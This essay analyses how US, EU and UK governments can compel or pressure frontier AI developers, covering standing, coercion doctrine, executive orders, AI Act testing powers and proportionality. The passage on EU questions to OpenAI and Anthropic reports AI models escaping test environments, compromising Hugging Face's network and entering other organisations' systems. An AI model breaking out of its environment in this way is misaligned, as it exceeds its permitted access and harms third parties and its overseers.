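Two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had pressed platforms such as Facebook to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), six Supreme Court justices held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case. Standing requires an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Each user had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before the platform suppressed that user's posts. The platforms had been removing similar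 posts long before the officials intervened, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Murthy v. Missouri* points out, so it was hard to tell which removals the government had caused.

A developer would find government coercion easier to prove than its customers would, because it knows who called and why it gave way. Suppose a security firm is dropped from the list of companies that may use Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic was already choosing its own partners when it announced the model, so the government would argue that Anthropic had also chosen to drop the firm. The firm would need officials' emails to show otherwise, and it could not normally demand them before filing a lawsuit.

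A developer that argues officials exceeded their legal powers faces a different obstacle, because under the Administrative Procedure Act judges generally review only an agency's final decisions, which normally means decisions with legal consequences. The government would argue that a request has no legal consequences. A written condition or a refused release might persuade a judge that it does, but a company that received only a phone call would have little evidence to present.

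### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which offers voluntary early testing, on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gives the government 30 days before the developer releases a model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, so the public may have to wait longer than 30 days.

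The White House had considered a 90-day review, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that companies objected that a longer review would slow their releases. The shorter period suggests that the industry had some bargaining power when officials wrote the order.

The order covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone design a pathogen but could not break into networks. The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The test is a classified benchmark, and officials share its results with developers "as appropriate". A developer could therefore learn that its model is covered without learning where the threshold lies, which would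 make the decision hard to contest.

In return, the order promises "appropriate" protection for confidentiality and intellectual property, security against hackers and disloyal insiders, and limits on how officials use and disclose what they receive. Mondaq notes that officials still had to work out the details, including safeguards for model weights. The order also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer would still need the specific written promise of secrecy on which a later takings claim would depend. The Congressional Research Service also warns that a government store of sensitive model details could attract hackers.

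The clause disclaiming any licensing requirement stops officials from citing the order as authority for a licence, but not from using another law, and a later clause preserves all existing agency powers. The Commerce Department could therefore impose an export licence on Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order's wording. Still, a developer could cite the disclaimer if officials claimed a general power to approve releases, because the president had declined to create one.

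Under the coercion test, the order alone looks like an invitation. It mentions no penalty for staying out, and the NSA does not license AI companies. But Mondaq suggested participation might become nearly mandatory, because a company that refused would risk its reputation and closer security scrutiny. The June export letter made that risk much more concrete. The government would answer that it acted against Anthropic over a specific weakness in a model's safeguards, not because the company had refused tests. On the public evidence, Anthropic has a fair argument that it later promised expanded early access under pressure. Other developers have a weaker argument because they received no such letter.

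### Choosing who may use a model

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) explained that the two developers had previously made that choice themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing, its programme for Mythos, and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. Both now needed government approval for their partner lists, under a federal programme called Gold Eagle. The White House denies that it approves releases and has called participation "voluntary".

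The June order lets developers "collaborate" with the government to select trusted partners, which is different from requiring a company to get its list approved. Officials had until 1 August to design the framework, so they were apparently choosing users before its rules were due. The framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A customer that lost access could not tell whether an official had followed the rules.

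VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, went further in December, reporting that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, sometimes slowing them down. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime. His account is hard to reconcile with the White House's denial, but he did not name the models or explain what would have happened if a developer had released one anyway. The second omission matters more legally, because a rejection that a developer can ignore without consequences is only advice.

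Emil Michael's remark that export controls can keep AI companies in line is some evidence about the consequences of refusing. He does not run the Commerce Department, which issues export letters, but the Rhode Island commission could not prosecute anyone either. He made the remark after the July decisions, so it cannot show what developers feared at the time. It would carry much more weight in a dispute over a later request, especially if he made that request himself.

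The evidence of coercion is stronger for the partner lists than for the order's 30-day offer, because officials had used a severe power a month earlier and both developers reportedly gave up a choice they had been making themselves. But the developers would have to show that the pressure violated a right. If access to a model is a service and not speech, *Vullo* does not help them, and they would have to argue that no law let officials choose the developers' customers. That argument is good on the merits but would be hard to bring before a judge, because the White House says it made no decision.

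### The White House accord

On 12 September Amodei publicly called for more oversight, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. On 29 September the leading developers signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, in which they agreed to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen found in early December that no new law and no real enforcement had followed.

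A meeting on 3 December between officials and six of the signatories produced some deadlines for the accord. According to CNA, the companies are to have their outside auditors and an internal team to monitor model safety in place by the end of the year. By then they are also to announce how they will prevent models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as had already happened in several incidents that year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

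The accord shows the least sign of coercion. The companies had asked for oversight, the terms mostly concern their own management, and nobody has reported a threat against a company that refused to sign. Officials who controlled export licences were present, but that alone cannot amount to coercion, or no regulated company could ever make a voluntary agreement with its government.

A voluntary promise can become binding later. The Federal Trade Commission treats a company's false public statements about its own practices as deceptive, and has often used this power against companies that broke their privacy policies. A developer that advertised its compliance with the accord but never hired an auditor could face the same charge. The risk is lower for the board reviews, which the companies only "will aim" to hold by 31 January, because a company can miss that date without having deceived anyone.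 Lawyers who expect pressure to sign such an agreement should check whether each clause states a commitment or only an aim.

### The request to pause cryptography research

VandeHei reported that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause this research. The agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei wrote that some intelligence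 officials feared China would steal the results, and that it was unclear whether every company had paused.

The two companies responded on 5 December in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They said they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. The companies did not mention a request to pause. They argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which AFP took as apparent confirmation that the testing continues (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The NSA did not immediately answer AFP's questions.

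On what is publicly known, a court would probably treat this as persuasion. The agency reportedly made a request, and no report mentions a penalty. The companies also reacted differently from Silverstein and Lloyd's, announcing no pause and publicly arguing against slowing down. On 30 November, apparently after the request, Anthropic published a different attack on newer encryption standards. That attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so officials may not have minded, but its publication suggests the company did not feel bound to stop all work in the field.

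The NSA's position still gives its requests unusual force. Its director decides which models the June order covers, and Jay Clayton, who oversees the agency as Director of National Intelligence, also leads the president's AI task force. If an official had hinted that pausing the research would make a company's next release go more smoothly, the case would look much more like *Vullo*. Nothing published so far shows such a hint, though only the participants would know of one.

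If a developer proved coercion here, it would have a stronger constitutional claim than in any other episode, because research findings are speech and the government would face the heavy burden it failed to meet in the Pentagon Papers case. The government would struggle most to defend an open-ended requirement that all future research go through a team coordinating with the NSA. That requirement would give officials a lasting say over a branch of a private company's work, and the NSA has mixed interests in that work because it both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones.

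An outside cryptographer who sued to read the findings would probably lose for lack of standing. *Murthy* would require the cryptographer to show that officials had caused the companies' silence, but the companies had their own reasons for it, since security researchers commonly keep a flaw quiet until others can repair it.

### The case for asking quietly

Officials can make a request in an afternoon, whereas Congress has gone years without passing a general law on frontier AI. Acting quickly brought results in the cryptography episode. The government issued a public warning on 2 December, and eight large technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, backed its call to adopt newer encryption standards, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their move to those standards by several years, to the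 first half of 2027. VandeHei called the approach "smart, proactive thinking".

Secrecy also has a justification, because a published order to stop work on a particular cipher would have shown foreign codebreakers where to look. Companies may prefer a private request because they can argue with it, and the shortening of the planned review from 90 days to 30 suggests that officials sometimes listen. Cooperation also lets the government use knowledge that only the developers have.

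These arguments support informal requests in the first days of an emergency much better than a permanent system. Officials can keep a demand secret and still have a judge review it. The FBI, for example, can demand certain customer records from a phone company and forbid it to mention the demand. If the company objects to the gag order, the government has 30 days to ask a judge to approve the order. Congress could write a similar rule for requests to withhold AI research. The justices in *Vullo* were particularly wary of threats made in private, because voters cannot punish an official for something they never hear about.

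A developer's consent is also limited evidence that an agreement is fair. A developer that needs an official's goodwill for its next release will often accept a request it considers unlawful, and it can pass the burden on to people who agreed to nothing, such as customers left off a partner list. The developer may even benefit if the agreement burdens a smaller rival more.

Informal arrangements also cannot bind a developer that refuses to cooperate. Amodei made this point in November when he proposed letting the government block training or releases, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as VandeHei and Allen reported. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, replied that large developers could absorb the cost of such rules but start-ups could not. Congress could meet part of that objection by exempting small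 models, and a statute would at least give start-ups a published rule they could object to.

Until Congress acts, a developer can protect itself by replying to each request in writing and asking which law the official relies on, when the request expires and what will happen if the company declines. If the official answers that nothing will happen, the company can decide freely. If the official mentions an export licence or refuses to say, the company has begun to gather the evidence of coercion that Lloyd's customers needed in *Vullo*. If it then complies, it should record that it does so under protest.

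## European and British limits

US officials have got much of what they wanted from AI developers by asking. The European Union relies more on a statute, the AI Act of 2024, under which officials must put a demand in writing, give reasons and defend it in court if the company sues. The United Kingdom has no equivalent law. Its government tests frontier models by agreement with developers, though it also has a compulsory power over communications companies that it uses in secret. EU and British judges both ask whether a demand is proportionate, a question American judges usually consider only as part of another test.

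### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American ones. Each must document how it trained and tested the model. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations carries "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Commission does so through its AI Office.

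| Article | What it provides | What the Commission must show or do first |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Requests for documents and information | The Act requires the documents, or the Commission needs the information to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluation of the model, by officials or outside experts | The documents were not enough to judge compliance, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| 93 | Orders to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step is necessary and appropriate; an order to reduce risks also needs an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
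| 94 | Procedural rights for the developer | Exact grounds, and normally at least ten working days to reply |
| 101 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach, and preliminary findings that the developer could answer |

A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. EU courts have enforced similar requirements in competition cases. In 2016 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled a demand for information from the German company HeidelbergCement because the Commission was still describing its suspicions vaguely more than two years after inspecting cement makers. The Court has also held since 1989 that the Commission cannot make a company give answers that admit an infringement, a protection that American companies lack. Neither rule would let a developer withhold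 existing test results.

Article 92, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows officials to evaluate a model either to check compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. They must request documents first when checking compliance, but can go straight to testing when investigating a systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. An alert therefore helps them but is not required. They may ask for access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model.

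*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a procedural regulation, sets out what this access can include. The Commission's decision must specify the tools, components, conditions and deadline, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. But the access can extend to the weights, the machines that host the model and everything the developer's employees can reach. This goes much deeper than the testing order, under which the weights stay with the developer.

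The Commission may also make the developer switch off logs of what the testers do. This is reasonable, since a developer that saw the test questions could train its next model to pass them. But without logs, the developer could not tell whether a tester had copied its weights, or prove later where a leak began. The regulation allows the measure only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. A developer could therefore offer to stop recording the testers' requests while still recording transfers of large files.

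Outside experts must protect what they learn. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it looks at the expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to the expert chosen. The people who best know how to test frontier models often work for the companies that make them, so the independence check could count against some of the strongest candidates.

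Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission needs serious and substantiated concern before it can order a developer to reduce a risk, but the Act sets no such threshold for the harsher step of withdrawing the model. A court would probably fill this gap by applying proportionality and asking why reducing the risk would not have been enough. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding by formal decision. American developers made similar promises in the White House accord, but there was no formal decision that anyone could enforce or challenge.

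A new power in the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if the matter is urgent, there is a threat of serious damage and there appears to be an infringement. The Act as adopted in 2024 has no article on interim measures for models, so a developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that only legislators can grant. The Commission would cite the 1980 Camera Care case, in which the Court of Justice found that it could order interim measures in competition cases although the legislation did not mention them. It could add that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. The Commission has the stronger argument as long as the ban is short and preserves the situation until a full decision.

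The protections in Article 94 of the EU AI Act come from the EU's general rules on unsafe products. In an emergency, officials can act before hearing the company, but they must then hear it as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. They must still give their reasons, which Commerce Secretary Lutnick did not do in his June letter to Anthropic. A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer and may see the documents against it. Its outside lawyers and technical experts may normally read the unredacted file, except for the Commission's internal papers and some confidential material.

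The fines are large enough to make refusal unattractive. A developer with €40 billion in annual turnover could owe €1.2 billion for denying access to a model. The maximum fine under the US Defense Production Act would be trivial for a company of that size. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the EU fine.

### Rights under the EU Charter

The Commission must respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and foreign companies can rely on it. The Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16), property (Article 17), homes and communications (Article 7), and access to a court (Article 47). Under Article 52, any limit on these rights must be set by law, serve a recognised public purpose, be proportionate to that purpose, and leave the essence of the right intact.

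The freedom to conduct a business is the weakest of these limits. In 2013 the Court of Justice upheld an EU rule that made the broadcaster Sky Österreich let a rival show short extracts from football matches to which Sky had bought exclusive rights. Sky could charge only the cost of giving access. The Court thought the public's interest in news justified the burden. A developer that relied on this freedom alone to object to giving testers access would probably fare no better, since preventing cyberattacks is at least as important as letting the public see news reports of football matches.

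Privacy rights offer more protection when an investigation goes beyond its authorised subject. The Court accepts that Article 7 can protect business premises, but it does not require a warrant if judges can review the inspection afterwards. In 2015 it annulled two of the Commission's decisions to inspect Deutsche Bahn, the German railway, because officials had told an earlier inspection team about a separate suspicion that the team's inspection order did not cover, and the team had returned with documents about it. By the same logic, testers who obtain a model to study its hacking ability could not use that access to look for copyright violations. The AI Act also gives the Commission no express power to enter a developer's building, although the EU's Digital Services Act expressly allows it to inspect the premises of large online platforms.

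A developer has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision. Suing does not suspend the demand. To get a suspension, the developer must persuade the court's president that it has a plausible case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Lost revenue rarely qualifies, because a court can award money later, but the loss of a secret might. In 2013 EU judges stopped the Commission from publishing information that the glassmaker Pilkington called confidential, pending their decision in the case. Of the demands the July regulation allows, a developer has the best chance of suspending one for access to weights.

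### Weighing a testing demand

Suppose a model on sale in Europe breaks into a hospital's network. The Commission issues a decision demanding 30 days of access to the model and a copy of its weights to run on the Commission's own machines without logs. The developer asks the General Court to annul the decision.

The aim is legitimate because the Act requires the Commission to investigate systemic risks. The judges would next ask whether access to the weights suits that aim, and there is a sound argument that it does, because deeper access makes tests more reliable. But the Commission would have to identify a question it could not answer through an ordinary interface. EU judges leave complex technical assessments largely to the Commission, though they check that its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete.

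The demand for a copy would probably fail the necessity test. If the Commission's testers can run the same experiments on the developer's machines, they can learn as much without creating a second copy that foreign spies could steal. The Commission could still justify a copy by showing that the developer had interfered with earlier tests or that its machines were too insecure to use. The developer probably could not defeat the demand for 30 days of access. It could keep selling the model throughout, so its burden would be mainly some engineers' time, which the judges would weigh against the risk to hospitals.

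This reasoning produces a more precise result than the American law on records and inspections. A US judge would ask whether any statute authorised the test and, if none did, would consider nothing further. In the EU, the authority would be clear, so the judges could uphold most of the demand and annul only the part that went too far.

### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first made major use of these powers after AI models escaped from test environments in the summer. In July, OpenAI's models compromised the network of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude got into the systems of three organisations after a testing partner mistakenly left it connected to the internet. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, convened the scientific panel on 9 October and then confirmed that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information,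 according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

Each company received two requests, and the Commission had their replies by 24 November. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that officials want to know how many incidents there were, which of them affected European companies and how the developers have changed their risk assessments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. A formal opening would signal that a fine is possible but add little to the Commission's investigative powers, which it can use beforehand.

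The companies' main defence would be an exemption in Article 2 for "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market. Some lawyers told the press that the Act therefore does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during tests but begin to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

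The official's test is hard to find in the Act. The exemption depends on whether the developer has put the model on the market, which the Act defines as supplying it commercially for the first time, and an escape is not commercial supply. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but it defines this as deliberate testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended the models to attack Hugging Face.

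The Commission has stronger arguments. Article 55 makes developers assess systemic risks from the "development" of their models as well as from their sale. The Act's preamble adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, although a preamble can only help to interpret the articles. The duty and the exemption are consistent if a developer must account for risks from a model's development once that model is on sale. On that reading, the duty applies to Anthropic and OpenAI for any model involved that they released in Europe, whether before or afterwards. The exemption should protect them for any model that never left the laboratory. Both companies also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which asks developers to manage risk throughout a model's life, but the code cannot extend the Act beyond its text.

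The breach at Hugging Face also came before Article 101 took effect on 2 August, and under the Charter no one may receive a heavier penalty than the law provided at the time of the offence. The Commission would do better to base a fine on conduct after that date, such as the company's failure to correct an inadequate risk assessment or a misleading answer to the October questions.

### Depriving an owner or controlling use

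All EU countries and the United Kingdom also belong to the European Convention on Human Rights, which a separate court in Strasbourg enforces. One of its protocols protects possessions and distinguishes between depriving owners of them and controlling how owners use them. A state must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value when it deprives an owner of it, but often owes nothing when it controls use.

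The leading case is Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden (1982). Stockholm held permits to expropriate two city-centre properties, one for 23 years and the other for eight, and banned building on the sites for even longer, but it never took either property. The European Court of Human Rights found no deprivation because the owners could still live in their buildings or sell them. But it ruled for the owners by ten votes to nine because the city had upset the fair balance between the public interest and their rights. They had carried an "individual and excessive burden" with no way to shorten the permits or claim compensation.

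An AI developer could use that reasoning against a release-stop or approval order. Both control the use of a model without taking it, and in the United States the owners of the closed gold mines received no compensation for a similar restriction. At the European Court of Human Rights, an open-ended ban with no review and no compensation would be vulnerable even if the developer kept its property. An 18-day ban, like the American one in June, almost certainly would not be.

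The weights order is harder to classify. In 1990 a body that then screened cases for the Strasbourg court treated a compulsory licence on a patent held by the drug company Smith Kline and French as control of use, and rejected the company's complaint. Government lawyers would argue that the weights order is also a compulsory licence. The developer would answer that weights, unlike a published patent, lose most of their value once others hold a copy. If the agency kept its copy secure, the court would probably treat the order as control of use, but the lack of payment would count heavily against the order in the fair balance test.

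Compensation can also fall well below the market price, even for full nationalisation. Britain nationalised its aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977 but based compensation on the value of their shares over the six months ending in February 1974. Some of the companies had become far more valuable by 1977. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the scheme in Lithgow v. United Kingdom (1986), leaving such choices largely to the national parliament. An AI developer's value can multiply in much less than three years, so a similar formula could cost its investors most of their gains.

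### The Bank Mellat test

British judges apply the Convention through the Human Rights Act 1998. They cannot strike down an act of Parliament, but they can quash a minister's order. In October 2009 the Treasury ordered British financial firms to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, which it suspected of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. The Treasury gave the bank no warning and no chance to reply.

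In Bank Mellat v. HM Treasury (2013), the UK Supreme Court quashed the Treasury's order against the bank. Lord Reed dissented from that result but set out the test that British judges now use. They ask whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure is rationally connected to the aim, whether a less intrusive measure could have been used without unacceptably compromising the aim, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm to the person affected.

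Five of the nine justices thought the Treasury had failed this test by singling out one bank. Any Iranian bank could have handled the same payments, and the Treasury had not explained why the others could keep trading in London. Six justices also held that the Treasury should have heard the bank's case first. The bank sued for damages, and the Treasury settled in 2019.

A developer in London could therefore make an argument that barely exists in American law outside bills of attainder, retaliation and a weak form of equal protection. If a British minister had sent Lutnick's June letter, Anthropic would have cited its claim that other public models could find the same software flaws. The minister would then have needed evidence that Anthropic's models posed a danger that its rivals' did not. He might have succeeded, given Mythos's reputation for hacking. But the decision was close, and the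 four dissenters were more willing to trust the Treasury's judgement on national security.

### The British cyber security bill

On 19 October 2026 the British government proposed an AI clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy and healthcare. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause's purpose is to find out how AI security incidents happen so that the government can prevent a repeat. Ministers are to set the details in later regulations, after consulting industry.

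Commentators disagree about how far the clause reaches. Miller writes in *Cyber security* that it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Reporting of near misses remains voluntary. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. She adds that an American developer could fall within the Bill as a critical supplier if a British energy company used its model.

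These readings can both be right, because one concerns what triggers the power and the other what officials may do once it is triggered. If the government can act only after a loss of control, it cannot demand tests of every new model. It might demand tests of a model that had caused an incident, which would resemble an evaluation under Article 92. The power's boundaries are unclear even to the government. When an MP asked in November for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her.

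Parliament had already worried about how much the Bill leaves to ministers. In the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, Lord Clement-Jones proposed removing a power to change by regulation the consultation and scrutiny required for a code of practice. Wide delegation has one advantage for a developer, because a British judge can quash regulations that go beyond the parent act or breach Convention rights. *Bank Mellat* would then apply to the details of those regulations.

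Ministers have ruled out going further for now. In December the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, suggested that developers must allow independent tests. Asked whether the law could force them to, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that Britain might lose access to American models as a result, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Research cited by Smith gives this concern some support, finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. But that research covers all kinds of regulation and does not show that a testing duty alone would drive developers away. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that in September ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. Such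 powers would be closer to the release-stop order.

### Secret notices to Apple

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a communications company a "technical capability notice". The company must stay able to help officials who have a warrant, which can include removing encryption that it applied itself. The Home Secretary must consult the company, consider the cost and feasibility, and judge the notice proportionate. A judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve it. The company needs permission to reveal that the notice exists.

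In January 2025 the government reportedly served such a notice on Apple, though it would not confirm this. The notice reportedly demanded access to backups that Apple itself could not read, for users anywhere in the world. Apple withdrew that level of encryption from British customers in February and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the bare details of the case secret. After American officials protested, the US Director of National Intelligence announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. By October the press had reported a new notice covering only British users.

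The narrower notice would be easier to defend as proportionate, but Apple could still raise the serious objection that a weakness built for British backups would endanger people who are not suspected of anything. In Podchasov v. Russia (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia could not make Telegram decrypt end-to-end encrypted chats, because doing so would weaken security for every user.

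An AI developer might also receive a notice, because the 2016 Act defines telecommunications services broadly and a chatbot stores its users' conversations. Officials could require the developer to keep those conversations in a form that it can hand over under a warrant. They could not use a notice to test a model, because the power exists only to support warrants and similar demands for people's communications and data. In Apple's case, a judge approved the demand in advance and a tribunal heard the challenge, protections that American developers lack when an official makes an informal demand by telephone. But the secrecy is a concern, because the public learned of the dispute only through a leak.

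### The testing order in Brussels, London and Washington

No government in the three capitals can today impose the testing order, with its 30 days of access before release, on every developer.

| | Brussels | London | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of every model before release | No authority, and the AI Act exempts most work before a model reaches the market | No authority; developers take part by agreement | No clear authority; the June executive order is voluntary |
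| Tests of a released model | Yes, on the grounds in Article 92 | By agreement, perhaps compulsory after an incident under the new clause | By agreement, or as an ordinary customer |
| Penalty for refusing | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | None yet | None in the order itself |
| Developer's best argument | The access is deeper than necessary | No statute requires it | No statute requires it |

In Brussels the order fails because it applies before release. The Commission has the strongest testing power of the three governments, but it could not routinely use that power to delay releases. It would have to wait until a model was released, or claim an apparent infringement and order an interim ban. A developer could expect to defeat a standing 30-day delay, but to lose most challenges to a test that began the day after launch.

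Britain could close its gap most easily, because British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament. In April 2025 Parliament passed a law in one day that let ministers direct the running of British Steel's furnaces, whereas President Truman had to give up the steel mills he seized because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A British testing statute with a short deadline and a right of appeal would almost certainly satisfy *Bank Mellat*. Ministers are held back by their dependence on foreign models. The Trump administration had stopped testers outside the United States from accessing the newest ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Britain's AI Security Institute resumed testing in October, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after work with the developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps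 up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

US export controls could also obstruct the European Commission. If the Commission demanded a developer's weights, the Commerce Department could require an export licence and refuse to grant it. The developer would then risk prosecution at home for complying and a European fine for refusing. Article 101 requires intent or negligence for a fine, so the developer could argue that its refusal was neither intentional nor negligent, and offer to let the Commission test the model on its American servers instead. EU judges would not have to accept a foreign government's order as an excuse, but they would have good reason to ask whether the Commission needed its own copy of the weights.
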